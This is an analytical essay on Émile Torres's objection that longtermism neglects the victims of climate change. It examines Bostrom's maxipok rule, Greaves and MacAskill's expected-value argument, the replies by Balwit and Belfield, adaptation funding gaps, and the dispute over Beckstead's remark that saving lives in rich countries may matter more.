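# Torres's climate-justice objection to putting existential risk first

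## How existential risk came to rank above climate change, 2002–2020

Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who writes on human extinction, argued in 2021 (as Phil Torres) that longtermism gives climate change too little weight. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. Torres objected that longtermists rank problems by their threat to humanity's whole future, and so set aside the harm warming does in poor countries because humanity as a whole would survive it.

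Supporters of longtermism come mostly from academic philosophy and from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and work to where they do the most good. People who ask governments to take the long view on climate or poverty generally mean decades or perhaps a century, as Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) note in *Essays on Longtermism*, while longtermists mean thousands or even millions of years. The ranking that Torres attacked took shape over roughly two decades, beginning with an attempt to classify disasters.

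### Bostrom's definition and his rule

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) classified dangers by how many people they affect and how severely they affect each one. Endurable dangers include a stolen car (personal), a recession in one country (local) and Bostrom's global example, the thinning of the ozone layer. Terminal dangers include a fatal car crash (personal) and a genocide (local). Bostrom called dangers that are both global and terminal "existential risks", meaning those that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential."

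Because of the word "permanently," a disaster counts as endurable if humanity can recover from it or find ways of coping, however many people die. Bostrom did not count a world war fought with conventional weapons, a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, or a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan as existential risks. He wrote that the two world wars, AIDS and the great plagues were tragic for the people they struck, but that for humankind as a whole they were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life."

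A catastrophe can count as existential under Bostrom's definition even if people survive it. In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, a 2015 article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Torres pointed out that a "terminal" event in Bostrom's usage may either kill people or drastically and permanently lower their quality of life, so some terminal events are survivable. Many other writers use "existential risk" to mean only extinction.

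The philosopher Derek Parfit had supplied a reason for drawing the line at recovery in 1984. He argued that if a nuclear war ended the species, the deaths of everyone then alive would be a smaller loss than the trillions or more lives that might have followed and everything those people would have achieved. On this view, a war that kills all of humanity is far worse than one that kills most of it, because only the first also destroys humanity's future. The reasoning has some odd consequences. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves considers a case in which Earth becomes uninhabitable after people have settled other planets and live comparably well there. She argues that this should not count as an existential catastrophe, because physical location has no intrinsic moral importance.

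Bostrom turned the definition into a rule of thumb, which he called maxipok. Someone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. In an earlier essay, "Astronomical Waste", he had argued that utilitarians who add up welfare across all lives and are neutral about risk should make reducing existential risk their first, second, third and fourth priority. Maxipok would give no weight to a seawall that spares a coastal region decades of flooding but has no effect on humanity's long-run prospects.

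Some longtermists have since turned against the rule, including MacAskill, who argued against it with a co-author in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* in January 2026. A shorter version, *Against Maxipok*, traces the rule to an assumption that possible futures are nearly all either very good or very bad. If many middling futures are possible, people can improve the future in ways other than preventing a very bad one.

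### The expected-value argument

Longtermists rely on expected value to argue that existential risks should come first, since a definition alone does not establish that priority. To calculate expected value, they multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill give the standard calculation and defend strong longtermism, the claim that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important choices today.

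They start with a deliberately low guess at how many people are still to come. If humanity stays on Earth for another million years, about as long as a mammal species might last, and ten billion people live in each century, the total is 10¹⁴, or a hundred trillion lives. Now suppose somebody lowers the near-term risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is a probability of 10⁻⁸. Then

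10¹⁴ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁶ lives,

so this sliver of safety is worth as much as saving a million people. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of the future population, which allows for space settlement and conscious machines, is 10²⁴. At that figure the same sliver is worth ten quadrillion lives.

The equation also applies to lives lost, which is why it matters for climate change. A disaster that was certain to kill a million people, but from which the world recovered, would weigh no more than a one-in-a-hundred-million change in the chance of extinction. The future population is so large that almost any present harm looks small beside it, even to someone who doesn't think a million deaths trivial.

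Whether anyone can actually buy such slivers of safety is a practical question. Greaves and MacAskill use antimalarial bednets as their yardstick, at about $4,000 for each life saved, and estimate what $100 would achieve elsewhere. Their figures for lives saved, or the equivalent in value, depend heavily on the size of the future:

| Use of $100 | If 10¹⁴ lives are to come | If 10¹⁸ | If 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
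| Bednets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Making advanced AI safe | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

On the low population estimate, only the AI entry in the table is more cost-effective than bednets, and it is also the least certain figure there. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion, carefully spent, would prevent one in a hundred such catastrophes. They acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists to guide the estimate. Their worked examples do not include climate change.

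The argument depends on counting future lives as much as present ones. Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest discount on future welfare, applied merely because it comes later, would defeat it. Their 2019 draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* includes a simple model with a constant population, an endless future and a discount of 1% a year. In that model, everything after the first century accounts for only about 37% of total value, so the far future no longer dominates. Most moral philosophers reject such a discount, and defenders of climate action would find it awkward to use, because much of the damage from today's emissions will fall on people not yet born.

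The basic version of the argument also assumes that the value of the world is the sum of the welfare in it, and that an extra happy life adds as much in a distant century as it would now. Some philosophers deny this, holding that extinction makes things worse only for people who exist, since nobody suffers by never being born. Greaves and MacAskill answer that AI could also leave a vast future population living under a bad and permanent regime. Those people would exist either way, and only how well they live would be at stake. They think the argument also holds if benefits to the worse off count for more.

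That last adjustment still leaves out the claim, which climate justice requires, that those who caused climate change owe duties to those it harms most. A sum of welfare, weighted or not, doesn't record who did the damage. Nick Beckstead's doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), made much of the longtermist case before Greaves and MacAskill did. In it, Beckstead considers only how good the consequences of an action would be for the world. He sets aside special obligations, justice, and how much the present generation should have to sacrifice, as good questions to which he has no quick answers.

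The calculation also takes small probabilities at face value, which is where its defenders are least comfortable. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a choice between saving a thousand people for sure and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, yet whoever takes it will almost certainly save no one and let a thousand people die. Greaves and MacAskill call this one of the most plausible ways for strong longtermism to fail, but they reply that the real probabilities are not so extreme. Cyclists sensibly wear helmets against a one-in-a-million risk of death, and on their estimate $1 billion spent on AI would have a one-in-100,000 chance of averting catastrophe. This reply works better for a government than for a donor, whose $10,000 might shift the odds by one in ten billion. It does not quite cover the textbook example either,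 since 10⁻⁸ is a hundred times smaller than the cyclist's risk. Beckstead had already encountered the same paradox and wrote that he had no solution to it.

In the 2019 draft, headed "Work in Progress", Greaves and MacAskill wrote that for a wide class of decisions one could often begin by ignoring everything that happens in the first hundred or even thousand years, and that short-run effects were "little more than tie-breakers." They dropped this line from the June 2021 version. In that version they confine the thesis to "the most important decision situations facing agents today", chiefly how to spend unrestricted money and which career to choose, and they deny that near-term benefits are "small in any absolute sense." Chapter 2 of *Essays on Longtermism*, which opens the book's main discussion, has the same title as the paper. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney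 point out the gap between the minimal thesis that the standard arguments support and more sweeping ones.

The softer wording does narrow the range of choices the thesis covers. It changes little for the choices that remain, because under the 2021 thesis any option close to the best overall must still be close to the best for the far future. Either version would lead a charity to the same decision between flood relief and pandemic defence.

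### Where climate change was placed

In 2002 Bostrom listed "moderate global warming" among the endurable global risks, with threats to biodiversity and major recessions, but added that calling a risk endurable does not mean it is acceptable or not very serious. He classed runaway warming, in which heating would amplify itself until the planet resembled Venus, as existential. It came eleventh in his list of sudden ways for intelligent life to end, which he ordered roughly by probability and offered as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, and asteroids just ahead of runaway warming.

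Beckstead gave climate a more prominent place. His dissertation, which also contains the remark on lives in rich and poor countries that Torres would later quote, lists catastrophic climate change among the threats that could destroy civilisation within a century, along with nuclear war, future bioterrorism and dangerous new technologies. He thought most of these had a small chance of causing collective destruction, and that the chance was hard to estimate. The word "catastrophic" matters because Beckstead's framework gives far less weight to suffering that does not affect later centuries. He applied this framework to factory farming and concluded that reducing the suffering of farmed animals would do very little to shape the far future, so he now considered the cause much less important, relative to others, than he had before.

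None of these writers denied that the world should act on climate. MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021), in *The moral case for long-term thinking*, list preventing climate change among the actions that can improve humanity's long-term prospects. Greaves and MacAskill go further and use the duty to act as a premise. Any serious climate policy alters who meets whom and therefore which people are born, so those who later suffer from warming could not say that a different policy would have made them better off. Some philosophers conclude that we owe such people less. Greaves and MacAskill answer that this would mean governments have no welfare-based duty to fight climate change, which they consider plainly wrong. Their argument appeals to the interests of people not yet born, so a Bangladeshi farmer with a claim against today's rich emitters would need a different argument to support it.

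Toby Ord, a leading longtermist philosopher, put numbers on the ranking in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 10 from AI that is not aligned with human aims. These were his personal judgements, based on the evidence available in 2020.

Climate change still ranked above nearly every cause outside existential risk, even though Ord put its existential risk a hundred times lower than AI's. On the low estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, cutting his climate risk by a hundredth of its size would be worth a billion lives, and the same proportional cut in AI risk would be worth a hundred billion. But the billion comes entirely from the remote chance that warming permanently wrecks humanity's future. Ord's figure excludes failed harvests and deadly heat in a world that recovers,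 which is the harm Torres accused longtermists of setting aside.

Effective altruists also choose among problems using a three-part test, which a *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* describes: importance, or scale (how much is at stake), tractability (how much extra effort would help), and neglectedness (how little money and work the problem already receives). Neglectedness matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first, so each further dollar usually achieves less than the one before. A problem as large as climate change can therefore rank below a smaller one that few people work on.

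Such a ranking is about where the next dollar would do the most good, so it can change as money moves. Greaves and MacAskill say neglectedness is crucial to their own argument. They are not sure whether strong longtermism would still be true if a tenth of the world's output already went to the best long-term causes.

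## Torres's 2021 objection about climate harm, and the first replies

Torres first attacked longtermism at length in a self-published mini-book, *Were the Great Tragedies of History “Mere Ripples”?*, whose title comes from Bostrom's remark about the world wars and the great plagues. Torres argued there that the ideology could lead to disaster if powerful politicians, or even lone actors, took its central claims seriously. Torres made the climate argument mainly in two 2021 magazine essays, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* in Current Affairs in July and a fuller essay in Aeon in October.

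### The argument in steps

Torres began the July essay with a remark by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has given large sums to research on existential risk. Tallinn told CNBC in late 2020 that climate change would not be an existential risk "unless there's a runaway scenario." Torres agreed that runaway warming is unlikely, though not impossible. Their complaint concerned everyone whom lesser warming would harm. Torres did not number the steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

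1. Reducing existential risk comes before any other way of doing good, because so many people could live in the future.
2. Money and effort are limited, so whatever goes to a lesser cause is lost to a greater one.
3. Humanity could recover from warming that stops short of a runaway, so such warming is not an existential risk.
4. The people whom it kills, impoverishes or drives from their homes therefore come low on the list.
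5. Most of those people live in countries that did least to cause the warming.

Torres concluded that longtermism is both mistaken and dangerous. Their examples of people it gives lower priority were the residents of the Maldives, who will lose their homeland; the 18 million Bangladeshis who may have to move by 2050; and South Asians facing heatwaves above a "wet-bulb" temperature of 95°F (35°C). The wet-bulb scale accounts for humidity, and above that point sweating no longer cools the body enough to keep a person alive. Torres wrote that, compared with humanity's supposed potential, all this suffering "will hardly be a footnote to a footnote."

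Torres's sources for the view that existential risk comes first were Bostrom and a line by Greaves and MacAskill about ignoring the first hundred or even thousand years. Greaves and MacAskill had dropped that line from their paper the month before. On limited resources, Torres quoted Bostrom's warning against frittering altruism away on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy," and inferred that these projects included climate relief in the Global South. In his next sentence, Bostrom made his advice conditional, writing that if existential safety does vastly more good than the alternatives, donors would do well to concentrate on it.

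Torres also quoted a passage in which Bostrom called ordinary warming "a huge harm" in absolute terms but expected other influences on economic growth to far outweigh its effects. Bostrom noted that world output had grown by some 3,700% over the twentieth century. Torres could have made more of this passage, because world output is a total that would not visibly change if the Maldives disappeared.

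Torres hardly developed the claim about who caused the warming, although the charge of injustice depends on it. Without that claim, the argument would apply equally to flood victims in Germany. In Current Affairs, they held the super-rich disproportionately responsible for climate change and traced the poverty of many countries to colonialism. They mentioned climate justice once, near the end, when complaining that some effective altruists wanted to talk more about climate mainly to protect the movement's credibility. Torres was more explicit in a January 2022 reply to critics, where they referred to people starving because of climate change caused by the Global North.

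### A false theory or a dangerous one

The claim that longtermism is mistaken is about the theory itself. If a moral theory implies that the loss of a country hardly matters, and that loss plainly does matter, then the theory is false, whether or not anyone acts on it. A longtermist can deny the implication, as one reader did in the discussion of *Were the Great Tragedies of History “Mere Ripples”?*. The reader argued that some things are bigger than others, and the smaller ones can still be bad. A longtermist can also accept the implication and argue that every rival theory has worse ones.

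The claim that longtermism is dangerous predicts how people who believe it will behave, so it needs evidence about those people. Torres cited remarks by rich men with ties to the movement. The investor Peter Thiel said in 2014 that people spend "way too much time thinking about climate change" and too little thinking about AI. Elon Musk said in 2021 that the current rate of emissions worried him less than the chance of "non-linear climate change" if emissions kept accelerating. Both men ranked the problems much as longtermists do, but their remarks don't show that they got the ranking from longtermist philosophy, and Musk was running an electric-car company at the time. Torres considered a simpler explanation for their views, that billionaires can buy their way out of the damage, but settled on longtermism as the deeper one.

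Peter Singer, the philosopher whose writing on global poverty helped to inspire effective altruism, agreed with part of Torres's objection. In his column *The Hinge of History* (Singer, 2021; reprinted by Common Dreams, 2021), he credited Torres with seeing that a focus on existential risk can shrink every other problem "to almost nothing" and offer a rationale for almost anything that improves the odds of survival. Singer recalled how Lenin and Stalin had used Marx's vision of communism to justify their crimes. He wrote that he was not suggesting any present advocate of focusing on existential risk would condone atrocities, but that Marx had never imagined a regime terrorising its people in his name either.

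Singer still supported reducing the risk of extinction, but recommended doing it in ways that also help people alive now and in the near future. He thought that helping people out of poverty and into school was as likely as almost anything else to move history in a good direction. If he is right, little of the conflict Torres objected to remains. But he gave no evidence for this, and Greaves and MacAskill's estimates suggest otherwise. On their middle figure of 10¹⁸ future lives, $100 spent on preparing for pandemics does 8,000 times as much good as $100 spent on bednets, counting only the nets' near-term effects. Singer didn't say which aim should take priority when the two conflict, and he didn't discuss climate change.

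### Balwit's reply and Torres's rejoinder

Avital Balwit (2021) answered both essays at length in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*. Balwit was then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed. She accused Torres of treating people's refusal to call climate change an existential risk as proof that they don't care about it, and she divided the issue into three questions.

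Balwit replied that longtermists do care about climate change. Researchers at longtermist organisations study it, she said, and longtermists have helped to send millions of dollars to climate charities. She said longtermists disagree about whether warming will raise the chance of extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers, because nobody knows how far it might provoke wars between great powers, slow technological progress or hinder recovery from a collapse. She argued that climate change should be called an existential risk only if the facts fit the definition, and that withholding the label doesn't imply accepting the harm, just as someone who calls one event a genocide and another a murder isn't condoning the murder.

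Torres conceded more of this than the tone of the exchange suggests. In Aeon they had called the method behind Ord's 1-in-1,000 estimate dubious. In the rejoinder they accepted that, on the longtermists' definition, it makes sense not to call climate change existential, and tentatively agreed that it probably wouldn't stop humanity from settling space in the long run. They objected to the definition itself, which puts a nuclear war that starves nine billion people in the same category as a future in which humanity lives well at roughly today's level of technology for 800 million years and then dies out. Bostrom's maxipok rule treats the two outcomes alike, though the definition alone doesn't imply that they are equally bad.

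The comparison with murder and genocide doesn't fully answer the objection either, because both of those crimes have victims. Longtermists give extinction extra weight mostly because of the people who would never be born, and Torres denies that their absence harms anyone. Torres still cares about people who will live in the future. In Current Affairs, Torres urged equal concern for people whenever they live, and gave the effects of warming hundreds or thousands of years from now as a reason to act. Balwit and Torres could agree on every fact about the climate and still disagree about extinction, because Balwit thinks an empty Earth would be a tragedy beyond the suffering of the last generation, with nobody left to hear music or laugh at a joke.

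Balwit also accused Torres of cutting qualifiers out of Bostrom's sentences. Bostrom's line about making existential risk the first, second, third and fourth priority begins "For standard utilitarians", and Torres left those words out. According to Balwit, Bostrom was working out the implications of a view he does not hold. Torres replied that their target was the view, whoever held it. That is a fair defence of criticising the theory, but it doesn't excuse the omission, because readers of the essay would mistake a conclusion for utilitarians for an instruction to everybody.

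In another passage Bostrom called a collapse of civilisation from which humanity might recover "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind." Torres quoted the phrase without the next sentence, in which Bostrom suggested that perhaps we should simply view both such a collapse and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes." Torres answered that these words have almost no influence in Bostrom's system, whereas maxipok has a great deal. The omitted sentence corrects the impression that Bostrom was indifferent to mass death, but it doesn't change his order of priorities, since maxipok still counts only existential catastrophe.

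Balwit overstated Torres's criticism as a claim that longtermists don't care, though Torres came close to saying so. In the rejoinder, Torres denied ever making so strong a claim, and the wording of the July essay mostly supports the denial. Torres wrote there that longtermists give themselves a "moral excuse" to dismiss or minimise future atrocities, and that on the longtermist view "we shouldn't be too concerned" about billions of deaths if enough of civilisation survives. Neither phrase amounts to a charge of total indifference. But Torres also wrote that it wouldn't mean much if longtermists "were to come around to 'caring' about climate change" for the wrong reasons, which implies that they had not yet done so. In the Aeon essay, Torres described longtermists as inclined to an "insouciant attitude" on the subject.

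Torres also insisted that they were criticising an idea, not the conduct of particular people. That describes their arguments about the size of the future, but not the passages on Tallinn, Musk and Thiel, or the closing complaint in Current Affairs about millionaires and billionaires who look to superintelligent machines while the planet heats up. How longtermists use their money is relevant evidence against those passages, though Balwit's figure of "millions" was vague.

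### Where the next dollar should go

Balwit's main defence of the ranking was that longtermists are asking "how can we do the most good on the margin?" and not how society should divide all its resources. Climate change already received $5–9 billion a year from philanthropists and hundreds of billions from governments and companies, while longtermist causes received roughly $200 million. A donor could want the world to spend far more on climate change, as she thought almost all longtermists do, and still give the next dollar to another cause.

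A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that the good done on a problem grows with the logarithm of the money spent on it, so that every doubling of the budget brings the same gain. If *w* is the weight of the problem and *S* the yearly spending, then

total value = *w* × ln *S*, and the value of one more dollar is proportional to *w* ÷ *S*.

Suppose one problem has a weight of 10 and a budget of $600 billion, and another has a weight of 1 and a budget of $0.2 billion. An extra billion dollars yields about 10 ÷ 600, or 0.017, on the first problem and at first yields 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5, on the second. The heavier problem yields only 1/300 as much per extra dollar. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the weights.

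The same model also supports Balwit's distinction between the next dollar and the whole budget. A planner who could divide the entire $600.2 billion afresh would do best to give about $546 billion to the heavier problem and $55 billion to the lighter one, even though a small donor should ignore the heavier problem for now.

The gap of a factor of 300 depends heavily on the assumption that value grows with the logarithm of spending. If value grew with the square root instead, returns would fall more slowly and the gap would be a factor of about 5.5. A budget may also be small because there is little useful to buy.

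Neglectedness is only part of the longtermist case. Suppose that warming short of a runaway greenhouse effect would kill a billion people. If 10¹⁴ lives are still to come, removing one percentage point of extinction risk would save 10¹² lives in expectation, a thousand times as many as preventing that warming. If both problems received $600 billion a year and the same amount of money solved the same share of each, the next dollar would still do a thousand times as much good against extinction. On the logarithmic model, it would do more good against warming only once spending against extinction passed $600 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy.

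Greaves and MacAskill doubt that returns would hold up nearly that far. Even so, equal funding would not make climate victims the top priority, and Balwit herself put importance ahead of neglectedness when she explained the ranking. She illustrated that importance with Parfit's comparison of the two nuclear wars. On the marginal reading, longtermists do not want to defund climate policy. But anyone who accepts the argument from the size of the future must still accept that the people Torres named rank low because humanity would survive losing them.

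### Money for adaptation

The hundreds of billions in Balwit's comparison are also a poor measure of how much help reaches those people. Much climate spending goes to mitigation, which means cutting emissions through projects such as wind farms and electric cars. A Bangladeshi farmer benefits from emissions cuts anywhere in the world, but they don't hold back water that is already rising. Protecting people from the effects already under way takes adaptation, such as sea walls, storm shelters and crops that survive drought.

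The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) tracks this money in its yearly Adaptation Gap Report, most recently published on 4 November 2026. Developed countries sent developing ones between $28.2 billion and $31.7 billion for adaptation in 2024, and international public finance for adaptation had grown by only $1 billion in a year, according to allAfrica's *UNEP Warns Developing Countries Face Widening Climate Adaptation Funding Crisis* (2026). UNEP estimates the need at about $305 billion a year by 2035, roughly ten times the 2024 amount. Governments at the 2025 UN climate conference called for adaptation finance to triple by 2035, but that would cover at most 29% of the need, according to Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026).

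Adaptation finance does not always rise with total climate finance, either. Eco-Business' *Five charts which explain the ‘gap’ in finance for climate adaptation* noted that adaptation finance from developed countries fell in 2023 although their total climate finance rose. Carbon Brief reported a UN warning that developed countries were set to miss the goal they adopted in Glasgow in 2021 of providing $40 billion a year by 2025. They would have needed to add at least $8 billion to the 2024 level in a single year. Finance between developing countries has grown faster, from $3.8 billion in 2019 to $9.6 billion in 2024, according to Xinhua's *UNEP urges increase in adaptation financing as climate risks intensify* (2026).

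These figures weaken the argument from neglectedness but don't overturn it. If the model treats adaptation as a separate problem, with a budget of $30 billion and, generously, the full weight of 10, an extra dollar spent on it yields 1/15 as much as one spent on the neglected problem. The ratio was 1/300 when the model used the climate total. The $30 billion also leaves out what poor countries spend on protecting themselves, so this calculation somewhat overstates how neglected adaptation is.

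Ranking causes by how much good extra money would do leaves out the claim of climate justice. If rich countries owe the Maldives sea walls because their emissions raised the sea, then any shortfall is an unpaid debt, and they can't settle it by spending the money where it would do more good. But the debt falls mainly on the governments of high-emitting countries, and much less clearly on a donor choosing between charities.

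Longtermist donors could not have closed the gap in adaptation funding. The $200 million a year that Balwit reported for longtermist causes is less than 1% of what developed countries sent for adaptation in 2024, and the whole $20 billion that she said philanthropists had committed is less than that one year's total. Longtermism could do climate victims much harm only by influencing governments, and in Current Affairs, Torres named no government that had cut climate aid for longtermist reasons.

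## The dispute over Beckstead's 2013 remark on lives in rich and poor countries

Torres also drew on a paragraph from page 11 of Beckstead's dissertation, where Beckstead compared saving a life in a rich country with saving one in a poor country and leaned towards the former.

### What Beckstead argued

Beckstead separates an action's direct benefits from its indirect effects on later people, which he calls ripple effects. If somebody cures a child's blindness, the direct benefit is a better life for the child. The parents also gain free time, the school saves money, and the child grows up to be a more productive worker. These changes affect other people, who affect others in turn. Many economies have grown exponentially since the Industrial Revolution, so an early gain may compound. Beckstead thought the benefits to later generations might eventually exceed the benefit to the child.

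He applied this to rich and poor countries as follows:

1. The ripple effects of saving a life may outweigh the direct benefits.
2. Rich countries innovate substantially more, and their workers produce much more.
3. Saving a life in a rich country may therefore have larger ripple effects.
4. So it now seemed more plausible to him that saving a life there is "substantially more important", "other things being equal."

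Beckstead noted that, by ordinary humanitarian standards, saving a life in a rich country is about as important as saving one in a poor country. He didn't suggest that the person in the rich country deserves more concern.

On the page before the remark, Beckstead wrote that no one knows how far the ripple effects of ordinary actions reach into the far future, or how positive they are. He offered the comparison between saving lives in rich and poor countries as an example of what might follow if the best ways of shaping the future are broad, such as improving education, rather than targeted, such as deflecting an asteroid. He also left justice and special obligations aside in the dissertation, so the comparison doesn't settle whom anyone ought to save.

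Still, the remark was more than a passing thought experiment. Beckstead stated the conclusion as his own view, in a section on why his question matters in practice. He returned to the example on page 72, remarking that people wouldn't normally give ripple effects much weight when deciding which lives to save.

The weakest step in Beckstead's argument is the inference that larger ripple effects are better ones. Later in the dissertation he roughly estimated the value of faster development. He supposed a 1% chance of war between major nuclear powers over the next hundred years, a 1% chance that it would become a major nuclear war, and a 1% chance that such a war would end the species. If humanity got through this period in 99 years instead of 100, the risk of extinction would fall by a hundredth, or 10⁻⁸. With ten billion years of civilisation at stake, that would add 100 expected years. But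 Beckstead accepted that somebody else might calculate that faster development would shorten the expected future by 100 years. If so, the innovation he credited to rich countries could be a reason against saving lives there.

Beckstead also left out what rich people consume. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Valuing lives instrumentally leads to uncomfortable conclusions* estimated that an average life in Luxembourg uses 15 times the resources of one in Gambia. The commenter argued that if the planet's limits are close, saving a life in a poor country matters more than saving one in a rich country. Greenhouse gas emissions are also a ripple effect, and the harm from them falls heavily on the people Torres was writing about.

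### The charge of white supremacy

In Current Affairs, Torres objected that many countries in the Global South are poor because of Western colonialism, exploitation, political meddling and pollution. This history doesn't refute Beckstead's comparison, because a gap in productivity has the same future effects whatever caused it. But it does show that comparing only consequences can permit a country that impoverished another to treat the resulting poverty as a reason to put its own citizens first.

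Torres added that Greaves had explicitly endorsed the same view, but the evidence they gave doesn't support that claim. In the 2020 interview they quoted, Greaves said that there is "a clear place" for transfers to the global poor but that "something else may be better still." She didn't say that this "something else" was saving lives in rich countries.

Near the end of the essay, Torres suggested that longtermism supports "what Frances Lee Ansley calls white supremacy," citing Beckstead's conclusion. Ansley, an American legal scholar, uses the phrase for a political, economic and cultural system in which white people overwhelmingly control power and resources, not only for the conscious racism of hate groups. Torres had already made the charge in the mini-book on Bostrom's "mere ripples". Belfield (2021), in *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, quotes Torres as arguing there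 that giving to the rich reinforces "racial subordination."

In the discussion under Belfield's reply, a co-director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge said he found the label "white supremacy" misleading because most people take it to mean the belief that white people are superior and should dominate others, by violence if necessary. He thought the accusation was extremely serious even in the academic sense and needed very strong evidence. Torres defined the term in the mini-book, but in Current Affairs they gave only Ansley's name, and few of the magazine's readers would have known her definition.

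The charge is also hard to support in Ansley's sense. Beckstead's criteria are innovation and productivity, which would favour a life in Japan or South Korea over one in Moldova. Because so much of the world's wealth is in mostly white countries, a policy based on his comparison could well widen racial inequality. That is a reason to oppose such a policy, but Torres didn't show that any longtermist had adopted one.

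### The replies

In *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, Balwit called Torres's use of the passage, three sentences from a 198-page thesis, a "particularly egregious example of selective quotation". The charge is largely wrong about the Current Affairs essay. Torres printed the whole passage there apart from its opening words, "To take another example", and kept the qualifier "other things being equal." They did omit Beckstead's admission of ignorance and his decision to set justice aside. They also introduced the passage by claiming that, for Beckstead, we should "actually care more about people in rich countries", which he had not written. Giving some people priority doesn't require caring more about them, as when a hospital treats its nurses first in an epidemic so that they can treat others.

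Balwit defended the passage itself by saying that Beckstead thinks all lives have the same intrinsic value and was asking only which rescue would do more for people in the future. She added that other things are not equal, since donations go further in poor countries and the work there receives less money. Beckstead's conduct was consistent with this. In 2010 he joined Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities and which then dealt only with global poverty. He founded its first group in the United States and gave away thousands of dollars while living on about $20,000 a year as a graduate student. This is good evidence against any suggestion that he was indifferent to the global poor, but it can't show whether his argument is sound.

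Belfield argued instead that longtermists may fund scientists or charities in rich countries, but the people they mean to benefit are future generations, who have no vote and no means of affecting us. He found it ironic that a movement arguing on behalf of the voiceless was accused of white supremacy. His reply answers the claim that longtermists want to enrich the rich, but not the objection to Beckstead's comparison, which concerns two people alive today. A Bangladeshi farmer has no vote in Washington or Brussels either, and future generations' lack of a voice is no reason to pass over the farmer.

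It is less clear whether equal intrinsic worth settles the matter. *Valuing lives instrumentally* accepted that in practice cost favours saving lives in poor countries, but still described Beckstead's conclusion as disturbing. One commenter replied that some people's survival plainly helps others more than other people's does. The commenter argued that if all lives are equal in themselves, some are therefore more valuable to save overall, and that denying this would require ranking lives by their intrinsic worth, which is surely worse. The same commenter allowed that acting on such differences might still be wrong, because it could entrench existing inequality.

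A philosopher who starts from rights may refuse to rank the two people. In *Intergenerational Moral Inequality and the Long-Term Future*, Floris (2026) imagines a rescuer who can save only one of two passengers, Tom and Elena, from a sinking boat. Their rights to rescue are equally strong, so the rescuer should use a fair procedure such as tossing a coin. Floris doesn't discuss ripple effects, but on this view a higher salary would hardly be a reason to skip the toss. The nurse is a harder case, because treating her first saves other patients who also have a right to treatment. Beckstead's comparison falls between these two cases. The future people it counts are real beneficiaries if they come to exist, but nobody can trace how saving one office worker would help them.

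### What a life costs to save

The difference in cost that Balwit mentioned is large. Suppose, in favor of Beckstead's conclusion, that only ripple effects count and that they rise in proportion to income. A round figure for income per person in a rich country is $60,000 a year. In Ethiopia, it was about $2,320 in 2021, adjusted for local prices, according to *Helping animals or saving human lives in high income countries*, an unsigned essay written for effective altruists. Saving a life in the rich country would then have about 26 times the ripple effects of saving one in Ethiopia (60,000 ÷ 2,320).

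Greaves and MacAskill put the cost of saving a life with bednets at about $4,000. Saving a life in the rich country is therefore better value only if it costs less than 26 × $4,000, or about $104,000.

| Cost of saving a life in the rich country | Multiple of the $4,000 bednet cost | Better value per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $13 million | 3,250 | Poor country, by 125 to 1 |
| $1 million | 250 | Poor country, by about 10 to 1 |
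| $200,000 | 50 | Poor country, by about 2 to 1 |
| $50,000 | 12.5 | Rich country, by about 2 to 1 |

The $13 million in the top row is roughly the value of a statistical life that American regulators use when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Economists derive such values from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. If people will pay $1,300 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk, the implied value is $13 million. A clinic or vaccination campaign in the United States could save a life for less, so the top row exaggerates the advantage of giving to poor countries. The lower rows show how the answer changes.

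Income may also understate the gap in innovation. By the essay's figures, rich countries had about 48 times as many researchers per million people as Ethiopia. If ripple effects are proportional to the number of researchers per person, the break-even cost rises to about $192,000. But the calculation ignores the direct benefit to the people saved, and counting it would favour the poor country, where the same money saves more people.

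The essay's author reached the opposite result by assuming that the cost of saving a life also rises in proportion to income. Write *r* for a country's income per person and *r*₀ for a bare subsistence income, which the author put at about $314 a year. In this model

cost is proportional to *r*, and
long-run benefit is proportional to *r* × ln(*r* ÷ *r*₀),

where the logarithm stands for life expectancy, since people who live longer work for longer. Dividing benefit by cost cancels the income, so that

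benefit per dollar is proportional to ln(*r* ÷ *r*₀).

The logarithm is about 5.25 for the rich country and about 2 for Ethiopia, a ratio of 2.6 to 1 in the rich country's favor. The whole difference comes from life expectancy, and the author notes that the two countries tie if the model leaves it out.

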